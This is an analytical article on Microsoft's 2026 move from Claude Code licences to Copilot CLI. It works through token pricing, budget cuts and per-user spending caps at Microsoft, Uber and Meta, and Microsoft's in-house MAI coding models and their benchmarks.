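The best-known figures in articles about Microsoft's bill are Uber's. In April, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had used up its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. According to The Next Web, the share of Uber's roughly 5,000 engineers who used Claude Code had risen from 32% to 84% by March, and individual engineers were spending $500 to $2,000 a month on tokens.

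*Claude太贵了！微软砍掉超三成预算，Meta用户直接腰斩* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, wrongly gives the $500 to $2,000 as the monthly cost per engineer in Microsoft's Experiences + Devices division. The Jerusalem Post had made the same mistake in June. The more careful summaries of The Information's October article give no cost per engineer at Microsoft.

Microsoft's projected bill was also about ten times the high estimate for Uber. If 84% of Uber's 5,000 engineers each spent $500 to $2,000 a month, Uber would pay between $25 million and $101 million a year.

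Uber may have overspent mainly because its number of users grew. It spent a year's budget in four months, which is three times the planned rate. If Uber had budgeted for 32% of its engineers, the rise to 84% would have multiplied the cost by 2.6 even if each engineer's use stayed the same. Uber had encouraged this growth with leaderboards that ranked teams by their use of AI, according to Angelo.

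### What one session cost in mid-2026

In the earlier example of a forty-turn session, the input to the model starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 each turn, for a total of 1.96 million. Suppose the model writes 500 of the tokens added at each turn, or 20,000 in all, and the rest are file contents or test results.

The price depends heavily on caching. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each time the model rereads it costs a tenth of the normal price. If every call comes before the stored text expires, this session stores 88,000 tokens and rereads 1.872 million.

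Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8, from 27 May, at $0.50 per million tokens for rereading, $6.25 for storing and $25 for output. The session therefore costs:

1.872 × $0.50 + 0.088 × $6.25 + 0.020 × $25 = $1.99

Without caching, it would cost $10.30. The table uses the same assumptions for other models, with June list prices per million tokens from Anthropic and from GitHub's *How model pricing works*. The OpenAI and Microsoft models had no extra charge for storing text. MAI-Code-1-Flash is a small model that Microsoft trained itself.

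| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Forty-turn session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $3.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $1.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 | $0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $0.40 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.30 |

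Different models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 and later versions may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier models. A team that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could therefore pay up to 35% more for the same work, although both cost the same per token.

Costs also depend on how engineers work. On Opus 4.8, a session of eighty turns costs $5.53, which is $1.55 more than two separate sessions of forty. Breaks can also raise costs, because companies that pay by the token normally lose the cached text after five minutes. If an engineer goes to lunch after the fortieth turn, resending the conversation with the next question costs about $0.56, compared with $0.06 without the break. Anthropic estimates that a team of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session.

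Anthropic's example of an hour of coding on Opus 4.8 costs only $0.71, or $0.53 with caching. It assumes 50,000 input tokens, about as many as the first four turns send in the example above. The $1.99 estimate fits better with Anthropic's figures for real customers, since their average of $13 a day would pay for six or seven such sessions.

### How ending the licences could save money

Switching to Copilot CLI would not by itself have saved Microsoft money, because GitHub's June prices for Claude models matched Anthropic's, as did Microsoft Foundry's. An engineer who switched but kept Opus 4.8 and worked in the same way would still have used $1.99 worth of tokens in the forty-turn session.

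Microsoft could save on seat fees, but these were small. Even 10,000 seats at $20 a month come to $2.4 million a year, about 0.24% of $1 billion. Microsoft might not have saved that immediately. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, Anthropic charges seat fees annually, and customers who sign up online without a sales contract can't remove seats before the year ends. Microsoft presumably negotiated its own contract, the terms of which are not public.

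Microsoft's contract with Anthropic could even have made the switch more expensive. Some of Anthropic's older enterprise plans charged a flat fee that included an allowance of tokens. If Microsoft still had one of these plans, cancelling it would have moved work that the fee already covered to a tool where the company paid for every token.

Cheaper models offered much larger savings. In the example, Sonnet 4.6 costs 40% less than Opus 4.8 and MAI-Code-1-Flash costs 85% less, provided they finish the job in the same number of turns. GPT-5.5 costs one cent less than Opus. Copilot CLI makes it easier to try another company's model, although a Claude Code user could also have switched from Opus to Sonnet. According to the October report, Microsoft pushed its staff towards other models, which is evidence for this kind of saving.

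There is also evidence that Microsoft limited how much each person could spend. It didn't have to give up Claude Code to do so, because Anthropic's enterprise plan lets administrators cap spending for the organisation and for each user. The *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* recommends such caps, along with matching the model to the task, because Claude Code uses tokens much faster than ordinary chat.

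Microsoft's contracts with Anthropic have not been published, and Anthropic negotiates discounts for large customers case by case. GitHub sells Claude tokens at Anthropic's list price, so it would profit on them only if it paid Anthropic less. If it does, Microsoft may have been able to get Claude more cheaply through GitHub, its subsidiary, than through Claude Code licences. A $39 Copilot seat also costs Microsoft much less than it costs an outside customer, since the money stays within the company. These savings could be substantial.

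Copilot CLI might also have needed fewer tokens for the same work. It did in GitHub's benchmark with two Claude models, but Microsoft has not released a comparison from its own engineers.

### The billion-dollar projection

The Information's October article is for subscribers, and its details have spread mainly through summaries. One of the most detailed is *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news service 新浪财经 (Sina Finance). Two people who knew about the spending said executives had projected at least $1 billion a year. One of them said Microsoft then asked employees to use Claude less and the company's own AI tools more, and cut the budget by over a third. If the budget had been exactly $1 billion, less than $670 million would remain.

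Kanchwala reports that the $1 billion covered Claude Code, the Claude models inside Microsoft's Copilot, and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers. So when an engineer switched in June from Claude Code to the same Claude model in Copilot CLI, the cost moved from one part of that total to another.

The total also excludes spending by Microsoft's customers. *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that the cut applied to internal use and that Microsoft was still selling Claude through its cloud business.

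Both the $1 billion and the cut are plans. The headline of Sina Finance's bulletin says Microsoft is cutting its spending by a third, but the text describes a cut to the budget. Nobody has reported how much Microsoft actually spent before or after the change, and Uber's experience shows that a company can miss such a budget by a wide margin.

Sina Finance also describes how Microsoft tried to reduce its costs. A person with direct knowledge said Scott Guthrie, who runs Azure, and Jay Parikh, who runs developer tools, told staff to be careful about using AI models for coding. They asked managers to monitor how much their employees used the models and to favour those from companies other than Anthropic. A current employee said executives could now see each person's daily AI use and which models they chose in GitHub Copilot.

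Anthropic's enterprise plans also give administrators figures for each user and model, so Microsoft could have monitored Claude Code. But Copilot records the use of Claude, OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own in one place, which helps a company that wants its staff to move between them. None of the summaries gives this as a reason for ending the licences.

### A limit of $10,000 a month

According to the October report, each of the more than 60,000 employees in Microsoft's cloud and AI division had been able to use up to $100,000 worth of AI models a month. Microsoft had recently lowered the limit to about $10,000 in most cases.

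These amounts are ceilings, far above what Microsoft expected to spend. If 60,000 people had all reached the old limit, the division would have spent $6 billion a month, or $72 billion a year. At the new limit it would spend $7.2 billion a year, about seven times the $1 billion the whole company had expected to spend on Anthropic. Even if this division had accounted for all of that $1 billion, it would have spent an average of about $1,400 per person per month, or 14% of the new limit.

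Most users would never get close to $10,000. Anthropic says Claude Code costs less than $30 per active day for 90% of users, or less than $660 over 22 working days. To reach $10,000, an engineer would have to run about 230 of the forty-turn Opus sessions every working day. Someone who keeps many agents running at once could do that, and the lower limit saves money mainly on such people.

The new limit could still save a lot. If, hypothetically, 1,000 people had each been spending $30,000 a month, holding them to $10,000 would save $240 million a year. That would be most of the reported cut, and it would affect fewer than 2% of the division's staff. Without knowing how many people exceeded $10,000, it's impossible to say how much the new limit saved.

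Current employees told The Information that some engineers complained about the smaller budgets and about no longer being able to use models freely. If few people were near the limit, the complaints may have been more about managers watching which models engineers used. People may also use less than a limit allows when they expect someone to ask about their spending.

### Fewer users at Meta, but a large bill

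A fall in the number of users is weak evidence of savings, as Meta's figures show. Over the same period, the number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000, but IT Home reports that Meta still spent more than $105 million on it in 28 days. That is about $3,500 per remaining user, or around $1.4 billion a year in total at that rate.

Layoffs explain some of the fall in users. Meta had cut about 10% of its staff in the spring, which would account for 6,000 of the lost users if the cuts fell evenly. The company also encouraged employees to use its own tools. More than 30,000 were using the staff-only MetaCode, and more than 6,000 were using Muse Code, a direct competitor to Claude Code.

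The summaries don't give Meta's spending when it had 60,000 users, so the size of any saving is unknown. If the people who left had used Claude Code only occasionally, Meta may have halved the number of users and saved very little.

An average of $3,500 a month is at least 14 times Anthropic's figure for its enterprise customers and about a third of Microsoft's new monthly limit of $10,000. If Microsoft's engineers used AI as heavily as Meta's, the limit would affect many more of them than would be expected from Anthropic's averages.

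### How much came from the June switch

The table gives a rough upper limit on what the switch could have saved. It assumes that 10,000 people, at the high end of the "thousands" in press accounts, lost their licences and stopped using Claude completely from July to December. It compares the result with a cut of $333 million, a third of $1 billion.

| Assumed Claude spending per licence holder | Saving, July–December | Share of the cut |
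|---|---|---|
| $150–250 a month, Anthropic's enterprise average | $9–15 million | 3–5% |
| $830 a month, if $1 billion covered 100,000 engineers | $50 million | 15% |
| $3,500 every 28 days, as at Meta | $230 million | 69% |

The middle row probably gives the most realistic spending estimate, since it uses Microsoft's own projection and its approximate number of software engineers. But all three rows overstate the saving, because Microsoft still paid for people who kept using Claude in Copilot CLI. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper models, lighter use or better terms.

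The summaries date the executives' projection only to "earlier this year", so it is also unclear whether they made it before or after deciding to end the licences. If they made it afterwards, they may already have allowed for the switch, in which case none of the later cut would be due to it. The lower personal limits came too late to have saved much by October, though Microsoft could have included their expected effect in the revised budget.

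Falling prices will make it harder to tell how much Microsoft's own measures saved. The late November version of GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. At these prices the forty-turn session costs $1.21, or 39% less than it did on Opus 4.8 in June. Microsoft's bill could therefore fall by more than a third without anyone using fewer tokens. To separate the two effects, the company would have to compare token use as well as spending.

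### Whether the financial year explains the date

The end of Microsoft's financial year is a weak explanation for the 30 June deadline. A company that pays by the token saves money as soon as people stop using the tool. If Microsoft paid an annual fee per seat, it would have a reason to cancel on the contract's anniversary, but for licences that began in December 2025, that was probably not the end of June.

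Microsoft executives were still introducing division budgets in August and lowering personal limits after that, which is also evidence against a plan to have AI costs under control by July.

The Next Web gave another reason to think cost was the motive. If Claude had become cheaper to use at scale, it argued, Microsoft would have signed a favourable multi-year deal instead of ending the experiment. But according to IT Home, Anthropic said in its stock market listing prospectus that most of its large customers had no long-term agreement. Microsoft's lack of one was therefore not unusual.

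The October report is much better evidence that Microsoft wanted to spend less on Claude than the timing of the move was. The report also makes it more believable that cost was one factor in May, as Warren's sources had said. But the personal limits it describes came well after the licence decision, and Microsoft may have become more worried about the cost over the summer.

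## Whether the switch made Microsoft less dependent on outside model providers

The June switch moved most of the affected engineers off Anthropic's tool but did very little to reduce their dependence on its models. Microsoft didn't release an in-house model for complex coding work until November, more than four months after the deadline. Until then, engineers who wanted a powerful model in Copilot CLI had to use one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another outside company.

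A team can depend on a supplier in several ways. In the auth.ts job, if the harness can't run the tests before each commit, the team depends on the harness's maker to fix the problem. If only Claude can find the fault in the file, the team depends on Anthropic's model, whichever harness it uses. A team using Claude also depends on Anthropic's terms of service, which determine who may use the model and what Anthropic may do with the contents of auth.ts after the session.

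Moving to Copilot CLI gave GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, control of the harness. It could also make the models easier to replace, since GitHub could now change the default model for engineers who had relied on Claude Code. If Microsoft wanted to depend less on Anthropic, this was a sensible first step, but it also needed a replacement for Claude.

### A small model for everyday work

Microsoft introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash on 2 June 2026 at Build, its developer conference, less than three weeks after Warren's article. MAI stands for Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own models. According to the *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), Microsoft trained the model between March and May, so it was already building a coding model when it decided to end the Claude Code licences. This makes independence a more believable motive, though it doesn't show that one decision led to the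 other.

The model's parameters are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Dave Citron of the MAI team said on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that 5 billion parameters are active for each token. Using only some of its parameters keeps the model fast and cheap to run. Microsoft recommended it for everyday jobs such as answering questions about a repository or reorganising code, and called it a "small-tier" model in its summary of Build.

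The launch results compare it with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, on four sets of programming tasks.

| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens used by the MAI model, compared with Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 60% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 6% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 11% fewer |
| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 14% fewer |

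MAI-Code-1-Flash's lead on SWE-Bench Pro is large. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) advertises token savings of "up to 60%", but that figure comes from one of four benchmarks, and the savings are usually much smaller. Microsoft also ran both models in the Copilot harness for its Visual Studio Code editor, and had trained its own model in that harness. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a model inside Copilot, but it may exaggerate the model's general advantage.

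Beating Haiku doesn't show that the model could replace the larger Claude models, which engineers use for jobs that Haiku does badly. At June prices, the forty-turn session cost $0.40 on Haiku 4.5 and $1.99 on Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers would have little reason to pay five times as much if Haiku were good enough. When a commenter on Hacker News complained that Haiku was too weak a comparison, Citron replied that future tests would include more models, and named Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. Neither is a Claude model, so adding them wouldn't show whether the model could replace Opus.

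Another Microsoft result seems to support the opposite conclusion. At Build, Microsoft also announced MAI-Thinking-1, a larger model with 35 billion active parameters. According to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a transcript of the keynote, it scored 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, "right alongside" Claude Opus 4.6. MAI-Code-1-Flash scored only two points lower, so the small model also comes close to a large Claude model on this benchmark.

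This evidence has weaknesses. The two MAI scores may come from different test conditions, and Microsoft recommended the small model for lighter work. Opus 4.6 was also no longer the best Claude model, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 a few days before Build. In the keynote, Microsoft said it had "plenty more work to do" to get MAI-Thinking-1 into production.

Press coverage also overstated that model's result. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, wrote that MAI-Thinking-1 had matched Opus 4.6 at coding in blind tests. Microsoft (2026) itself reported that the model matched Opus on a benchmark, and that in the blind test people compared it with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 and preferred the MAI model's answers.

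### How developers used it

Data from actual use supports Microsoft's description of MAI-Code-1-Flash as a good small model. Xu (2026), in *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, compared the models that developers chose in Visual Studio Code between 2 June and 24 July. Developers kept more of the code from Microsoft's model than from Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini. Two larger models did slightly better. At commit, 3% more of the code from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had survived, and 6% more from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code.

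Luna and Kimi needed far more tokens. Luna generated 67% more per exchange with the developer and needed 17% more exchanges to reach a commit. Multiplying these gives roughly 95% more tokens per commit, and the same calculation for Kimi gives 115%. For routine work, a slightly worse result could be well worth accepting if it takes half the tokens.

Xu also reports a test in which Copilot's automatic setting assigned the model. This is better evidence than the first comparison, in which developers may have chosen different models for different jobs. People given Haiku were 11% less likely to come back within two days than people given the MAI model, and those given GPT-5.4 Mini were 6% less likely. But neither comparison includes Claude Opus or Sonnet, which Microsoft would have to replace to depend much less on Anthropic.

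In early June, when engineers were moving to Copilot CLI, its public version also did not yet offer Microsoft's own coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash. Microsoft had released the model only in Visual Studio Code, starting with a fraction of individual subscribers, and planned to add it to Copilot CLI later. It may have given its employees early access, as it had with Copilot CLI itself.

### Excel, Outlook and the OpenAI contract

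Bloomberg reported on 7 July that Microsoft's MAI models were handling some prompts in Excel and Outlook that had previously gone to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Wheatley's summary, one person familiar with Microsoft's AI strategy said the company was increasingly worried about the cost of the best outside models. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, adds that Microsoft used its own models where they made it easier to meet rules about which country a customer's data must stay in.

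Microsoft's own MAI models replaced outside models for only a small share of Copilot prompts. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) puts the number at tens of thousands of prompts a week, while Wheatley notes that Copilot handled many millions. For example, hypothetical figures of 50,000 prompts out of 5 million would give MAI models a 1% share. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

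Microsoft declined to comment on Bloomberg's report but confirmed part of it two weeks later. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) announced that an MAI model running in Excel was as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the most common tasks and cost less. Microsoft had made the Excel model by training MAI-Code-1-Flash, its small coding model, further on spreadsheet work. MAI-Code-1-Flash was thus helping to replace outside models in Office, though it was a poor substitute for Claude in difficult programming.

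According to Stan, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in 2025, and the new terms freed Microsoft to build competing models. The renegotiation supports Reuters' report in May that Microsoft was preparing for a future independent of OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about the Claude Code licences.

The OpenAI contract may even have given Microsoft a reason to use more of OpenAI's models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*, summarising a September 2025 report by The Information, says that Microsoft would pay to use Claude in Office but could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. If that was still true in 2026, moving an Office task from Claude to an OpenAI model would have saved money even without an in-house model, but it would also have made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI. The October instruction to favour models from companies other than Anthropic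 could have increased that dependence in programming too.

In the same month as the Excel announcement, Microsoft was becoming dependent on OpenAI in a new way. It told business customers in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* that Microsoft 365 Copilot would be able to use models running on OpenAI's own computers. This would make OpenAI a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customers' data on a supplier's behalf. Microsoft would keep running OpenAI models on Azure, but the new arrangement would give customers the latest models sooner. Customers could refuse, though they might lose some features.

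These decisions are consistent with each other if Microsoft wanted to get each kind of work done as cheaply as it could. It used its own models for common tasks that they did well, and OpenAI's for the newest abilities. Microsoft would then spend less on outside models but still need them for the hardest work.

### From MAI Code 1.1 Flash to MAI Code 2

In August, Microsoft released a new version of its first coding model. The new model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, could also read images. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* lists 138 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, so the new version is almost the same size as the original. According to the Polish technology site CentrumXP (2026), it performed better in Copilot CLI, cost three-quarters less, and would fully replace the original on 10 September. At that discount, the forty-turn session that cost $0.30 in June would cost about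 $0.07.

Developers can also download this version and run it on their own computers without paying for tokens. This option offers the most independence, because no supplier can cut off a model that an engineer has already downloaded. But an ordinary laptop can't run it well. The model uses only 5 billion parameters for each token, but the computer has to hold all 138 billion in memory. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* recommends more than 120 gigabytes. At Build, Microsoft had announced a developer computer with 128 gigabytes, which is just enough.

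On 17 November, Microsoft released MAI Code 2, its first serious candidate to replace a large Claude model, and a smaller version, MAI Code 2 Flash. GitHub (2026) recommends the larger model for deep debugging, changes across many files and reasoning about a whole repository. Unlike the model launched in June, both were available in Copilot CLI and on business plans from the first day.

In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI rated MAI Code 2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and at 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. The quality and performance percentages compare average scores on four benchmarks. If Opus completed 70 of every 100 tasks, MAI Code 2 would complete about 67.

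The price comparison needs correcting because Microsoft calculated the MAI costs at a temporary half-price rate, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), an entry in a British software directory. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026), an article from the Chinese site DoNews, gives the cost per task as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5, and reports that the Flash figures use the same discount. Doubling the MAI prices to remove the discount gives the last column of this table.

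| MAI model | Compared with | Share of its cost during the offer | Share of its cost at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 41% | 81% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 10% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 130% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | 40% |

At full price, MAI Code 2 is still far cheaper than Opus but only a little cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Flash version costs more than GPT-6 Luna. The discount matters less for Microsoft's own engineers, because the company bears the cost of running the MAI models they use, whatever GitHub charges customers.

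A model that does 96% as well on average could still leave Microsoft paying Anthropic a lot. Suppose engineers give 100 jobs to MAI Code 2, which finishes 67, and give the other 33 to Opus 5.5. At 吴's reported costs per task, MAI Code 2 would cost $31 and Opus $208. The $239 total is much less than the $631 for using Opus on every job, but 87% of it is still for Claude. The true share would probably be higher, since the jobs left over would be harder than average and use more tokens.

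Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes both models as built for "everyday enterprise coding tasks", and Microsoft doesn't present MAI Code 2 as a replacement for the best models in every job. TrustList reports that Microsoft had not yet tuned the two models for very long agent jobs. The engineers with the largest bills are probably the ones running agents for hours, so the MAI models may be weakest where Microsoft spends the most on Claude. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes the launch as a bet that customers need affordable models for particular tasks more than they need the best model for every job.

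Microsoft also produced these results itself, and TrustList found no independent test of the model. Microsoft ran the benchmarks in Copilot CLI, so they are unusually relevant to engineers who had switched to it. But they don't show how the model handles Windows or Outlook code, and Microsoft has not published how many of its engineers chose the model over Claude.

A company that owns a model can train it further on its own code, an advantage that a benchmark average can miss. In a testimonial on Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, a developer of automated-driving software describes training the Flash version on its past corrections for an industry coding standard. The company tested the tuned model on cases where the leading models' fixes had needed human rework, and in 44% of them the tuned model's fixes were ready to merge. Microsoft picked this customer for its advertising, and the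 task is narrow. But Microsoft has decades of corrections to Windows and Office, and a model trained on them might beat a better general model at routine repairs. Jha's argument about the harness would then apply to the model too.

### Anthropic's terms and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's rules on how long it keeps the text that users exchange with a model. An engineer working on Windows could send a large amount of unreleased source code in one session, so Microsoft has good reason to care where that code is stored and for how long.

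The restriction can't have caused the licence decision, because Microsoft had told its staff about the move by mid-May and GitHub didn't add Fable 5 to Copilot CLI until 9 June. But the episode shows why switching from Claude Code to Copilot CLI was not enough to escape Anthropic's terms. If Anthropic attaches a retention rule to a model, the rule can affect engineers who use the model through Copilot CLI just as much, unless GitHub has negotiated different terms.

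The choice of coding tool also did not protect Microsoft from the US export control directive that cut off access to Fable 5 in June. An in-house model would free Microsoft from another company's retention rules, but a similar directive could still apply to it, since Microsoft is also a US company.

Microsoft built its coding models with some of these problems in mind. It trained MAI-Code-1-Flash without distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and emphasised that it could trace where the training data came from. Training this way doesn't require a rival's permission to use the outputs of its models. Microsoft also decides what happens to the data that customers send. According to Xu, the company used signals from consumer plans to improve the model but did not train it on data from business customers.

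### Whether several suppliers are enough

Microsoft may also never have meant to stop using Claude. It had invested in Anthropic, committed to keep Claude in its Copilot products, and continued to sell Claude through Foundry. On the day MAI Code 2 came out, GitHub also added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to Copilot, which would be unlikely if Microsoft were trying to make its engineers and customers use only its own models.

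Offering several companies' models protects Microsoft from depending on any one of them. If Anthropic raises its prices or changes its terms, Microsoft can direct engineers to OpenAI's models without making them learn a new tool. Anthropic knows this, which should help Microsoft negotiate. On this view, the June switch made Microsoft less dependent on Anthropic even if every engineer kept using Claude the next day, because changing providers had become easier.

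This is a good argument, but it has limits. Engineers using Claude Code could already open Copilot CLI in another window, as Microsoft's March blog post recommended, so the switch only made them more familiar with an alternative they already had. The protection also works only if another model can do the job. Moving from Claude to GPT reduces Microsoft's dependence on Anthropic but not its overall dependence on outside companies.

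Satya Nadella said in November that Claude Code owed its success to Anthropic's work on the model, which suggests that the model matters most. If he is right, Microsoft took control of the part that is easier to replace, the harness (the software around the model). The BC-Bench results support his view, since a newer Claude model made a clearer difference than a change of harness.
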